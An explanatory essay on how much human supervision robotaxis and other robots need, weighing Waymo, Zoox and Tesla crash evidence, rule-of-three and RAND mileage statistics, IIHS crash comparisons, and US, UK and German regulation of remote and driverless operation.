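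Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, depends heavily on a bounded domain. Its cars in Las Vegas have no steering wheel, but they only serve a fixed list of destinations such as hotels and the airport, according to Understanding Robots. In San Francisco, riders outside its invited group must start at one storefront and choose from about a dozen hand-picked destinations. Engineers can check a dozen routes far more thoroughly than a whole city, but they can't check in advance what will be on the road on a given day. When a portable road sign blocked the lane on the writer's ride, the car reversed about 100 feet before changing lanes. An experienced driver would probably have moved over sooner.

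Waymo's cars can usually stop, but no stop in traffic is entirely safe. In September 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn when a motorcycle hit it from behind. Another vehicle then hit and killed the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Boing Boing (2025), which relies partly on Waymo's account. The Waymo was right to yield, so we can only judge whether a stop is safe by comparing it with the vehicle's other options.

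In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin detected its own uncertainty near a school bus, stopped and consulted a remote agent. The Waymo cars that set off too early near school buses there the previous autumn apparently failed to detect that they were uncertain. Outsiders can't tell which behavior is more typical.

A delivery robot does little harm on an open pavement, but it can become a hazard within a few metres. A Starship robot in Pittsburgh, though light and stationary, kept a wheelchair user in the road because it had stopped on a kerb ramp.

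There is not enough evidence to relax supervision of Tesla's robotaxis. Understanding Robots describes an almost flawless ride in one, but notes that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. Even 100 flawless rides would therefore show little about how safe a robotaxi is compared with a human driver.

Accountability requires disclosure as well as a known owner. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company did not fully report the crash to NHTSA. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants may make self-driving cars safer, but argues that nobody can hold companies across the industry accountable while they hide how much the assistants do.

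### Which conditions can replace others?

A robot need not meet every condition equally well, because some of them can partly make up for others.

| Condition | What can partly replace it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Detecting unfamiliar situations, together with a safe stop | A picking arm that sends a worker a picture of an item it can't grip |
| Safe stop | Enough awareness to continue to a better place | A car that leaves a busy lane after it loses its link |
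| Knowing its limits | A very orderly domain, or a fixed rule | A fenced arm under ISO 10218, or a car that never moves after a collision |
| Limited harm | Strong evidence that harmful mistakes are rare | A robotaxi |
| Evidence | Limited harm | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Someone answerable | Nothing, though it matters less if little can go wrong | None |

A robot needs both the ability to stop safely and knowledge of its own limits, because neither can replace the other. A vehicle that fails to detect a ditch will not stop for it, and one that detects the ditch too late cannot stop in time.

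### How many miles are enough?

If a robot causes no accidents in n miles, a quick calculation called the *rule of three* gives 95% confidence that its accident rate is below 3/n per mile.

The rule comes from finding the accident rate at which an accident-free record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. If the chance of an accident on any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, or about 3. Any higher value of p would make the record even less likely.

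Supervision can be relaxed on less evidence when failures do little harm. By the rule of three, an owner who would accept one broken plate in 1,000 trips needs only 3,000 trips without a breakage. If 100 flawless robotaxi rides covered 500 miles, they would show only that serious crashes happen less than once every 167 miles.

Comparing death rates takes far more driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, started from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo could cover it in 16 months at its recent pace of four million miles a week.

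One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles under the same assumptions, and two raise it to 578 million. Even then, we could conclude only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the RAND figure, but those miles included the fatal crash in Tempe. The American death rate includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison has to count that crash.

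The RAND benchmark isn't ideal for Waymo, however, because it covers freeways and country roads and counts each death once even if several vehicles were involved. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, allows a closer comparison. It found 4,895 cases of a human-driven vehicle being in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

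Waymo says its cars were in 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been, a drop of 95%. These figures imply about three such crashes, so at most about three were fatal. Three fatal crashes instead of the six expected of human drivers would be encouraging, but luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 15% of the time. Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether the cars are less likely than human drivers to be in one, so researchers also count less serious crashes.

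### The finding of 68% fewer crashes

Teoh and colleagues wanted to compare Waymo's crashes with those that human drivers report to the police. The raw figures are not comparable because self-driving car companies had to tell NHTSA about incidents that few drivers would report, including one in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

The researchers collected 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and 736 remained after they excluded incidents that involved manual driving or happened on private property, events that were not really crashes, and two reports with too little detail. They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents. Waymo's cars were driving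 with no one at the wheel in 64 of these.

Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 75%. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The reduction in crashes also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, a difference that could be due to chance. A robotaxi can control whether it hits the car ahead, but it depends on the driver behind to stop in time.

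The study has several limitations. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, though the researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, and Domonoske notes that many safety experts would prefer a comparison with professionals or people driving well. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the researchers could not adjust for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the car was empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

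The choice of human benchmark can also change the result considerably. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's figure gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues cover a much wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than people in both comparisons, 76% fewer in the IIHS data and 90% fewer in Waymo's own, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

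A review of more recent crashes supports the same conclusion. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. But crash counts leave out incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

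The IIHS result covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### Why new software and new cities weaken the evidence

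The rule of three applies only if future miles are like the earlier ones. They are not if a software update has changed how the car drives, or if the car has moved to a new city with different roads.

Suppose a company drives four million miles a week and releases new software every month. Each version covers about 17 million miles. If there are no deaths in that time, the rule of three shows only that its death rate is below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

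Miles driven before a software update still count as evidence, because most of the system stays the same, but the mileage doesn't show how much of that evidence still applies. Waymo's fleet had an excellent crash record, yet one software release led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Waymo says it assesses each release separately before using it and treats the crash figures as a check afterwards, which is the right order.

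A company can reduce the risk by putting new software in a few cars first. It can also track events that are more frequent than deaths, such as injuries. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the rate of deaths, so a rise in injuries should show up much sooner.

When Waymo enters a new city, it has driven too few miles there for a reliable comparison with human drivers. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues had only 0.56 million driverless miles and two crashes to analyze. Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but two crashes are too few to show a real difference. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet its cars were illegally passing school buses during that period, which the crash rate didn't reflect because nobody was hit.

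Some driving conditions are missing from Waymo's record. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the five cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence of how its cars would handle a Minnesota winter. Waymo plans to expand to about 20 more cities, according to Domonoske.

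### Taking people away in stages

Companies usually begin with a person in the car who can take over. They may then have that person watch the car from a remote centre, and later have staff help only when a car sends a request.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and drove just 74,000 driverless miles there that year. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed a million miles with nobody behind the wheel in January 2023. Its fleet has since grown to about 4,000 vehicles. But Waymo has also suspended its San Francisco service, during the December 2025 power cut, and recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the school bus fault. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road in October 2023 after the San Francisco crash.

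Tesla started later and expanded quickly. Understanding Robots reports that it had only a few driverless cars in Austin in January 2026, while its other robotaxis there still had a monitor in the passenger seat. By April, it had about 25 driverless cars in Texas. The number of vehicles registered for the service rose from 181 at the end of July to 578 by about the start of October, but registrations don't show how many had a human supervisor on board. Tesla had also registered 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. In California, every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver.

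At 100 miles a day each, 25 cars would take about 300 years to drive 275 million miles, and 578 cars would take 13 years. A company therefore has to expand before it can have good evidence about deaths, and the public bears some of the risk while the company collects that evidence. Expanding in stages limits this risk because the company can stop after a few incidents instead of hundreds.

Results from one stage only weakly predict results in the next. A safety driver prevents some crashes, so a good record with one on board may be partly due to the driver. Developers try to correct for this by analysing each intervention to work out what the car would have done alone. Testing with a safety driver is also not necessarily as safe as it sounds, because the driver can become inattentive, as in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg.

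The effect of replacing a remote watcher with help on request is even harder to measure. The federal crash data list a remote operator or assistant for every driverless Cruise crash and for no driverless Waymo crash, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. The database also doesn't distinguish remote drivers from remote advisers. Researchers therefore can't use it to find out whether either kind of supervision prevents crashes.

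### What the rules require

Brettin and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that remote driving should depend on whether the vehicle can stop safely by itself. Many operators choose where to allow remote driving by measuring the mobile network, which Brettin and colleagues argue is the wrong test because nobody can guarantee a connection.

Companies often present remote operation as a way to take a car through places its software can't handle. The proposed rule would limit this use, because making a car stop well in a confusing place might be almost as hard as making it drive there. Brettin and colleagues suggest that exceptions might be justified in emergencies, natural disasters and war zones, where people could die if the vehicle isn't used.

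Some existing rules already call for vehicles to limit risk on their own in certain situations. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remotely operated vehicles, calls for enough self-driving ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link to the operator fails. It also warns that stopping in a straight line is often unlikely to be low-risk. German law requires autonomous vehicles to recognise their limits and put themselves into a state that minimises risk. Germany's separate regulation on remote driving also requires a minimal risk manoeuvre but doesn't specify in detail how it must work.

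Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, so a car that needs someone watching remotely, ready to take control, would not qualify. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver in the IIHS study. The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

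California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. A driverless car must have a communication link to a remote operator. Because there is no driver to ticket, a state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

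US federal rules require much less before a car goes into service. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, but the software doesn't have to pass a federal driving test. NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. Companies must also report crashes, although an amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold for minor ones. They don't have to report mileage, so NHTSA can't calculate crash rates from these reports alone. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage reports for each location that separate supervised from driverless operation.

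### Reasons that better awareness would not remove

Even a robot that understood its surroundings perfectly might have a supervisor, for at least five reasons.

| Reason | What the person does | Why it would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Checks the scene after a crash and gives an account of it | Courts and insurers want someone who can answer questions |
| Law | Fills a post that a permit or regulation requires | The duty lasts until the authorities change it |
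| Public consent | Reassures passengers and deals with the police | People may not forgive a machine for mistakes they accept from drivers |
| Security | Looks out for theft, vandalism and hacking | An attacker can target a car with perfect perception |
| Training data | Drives or corrects the robot while it records | The company can use the recordings to teach other skills |

Public consent can matter more than average safety. Teoh and colleagues say that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety officials, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. A company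 that fears one terrible crash might keep remote staff even if they made little difference to its crash rate.

Security is a weaker argument for supervision than it seems. A supervisor may notice that someone has tampered with a car, but the link they use to help could also let an attacker in. Aurora reduces that danger by giving nobody remote access to its trucks' steering or brakes.

Tesla offers a rough test of how much the law determines supervision. Some of its Model Ys in Texas have driven with nobody on board, while those in California all have a safety driver. The cars probably have similar awareness, so the rules must account for most of the difference, unless the Bay Area is much harder to drive in. Using safety drivers takes far more staff, because each supervises only one car, while Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars.

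A legal requirement for supervision can be a response to limited awareness. California requires a safety driver until a company gets a driverless permit, and the company must first satisfy the state that its cars can operate without a driver. If Tesla showed that its cars could do this, the requirement would probably end. San Francisco's old rule that a person must stay close to every delivery robot is a clearer example of supervision required for a reason other than limited awareness.

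For robotaxis that already drive without anyone on board, the other reasons for supervision probably explain a fairly small share of remote agents' work. Most of the agents' known work is answering the car's questions about a scene or suggesting a way past an obstacle, and a more capable car would not need this help. Agents would still have to talk to police and passengers and arrange tows, but these jobs arise much less often. For robots in homes, the share could be much larger because of the demand for training data. For armed robots, the objection based on human dignity would remain.

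These estimates will stay uncertain while companies do not disclose how often a person's answer changes what the robot does. If answers almost never changed the robot's actions and a company still kept the same number of people on duty, limited awareness could no longer be the main reason for employing them.
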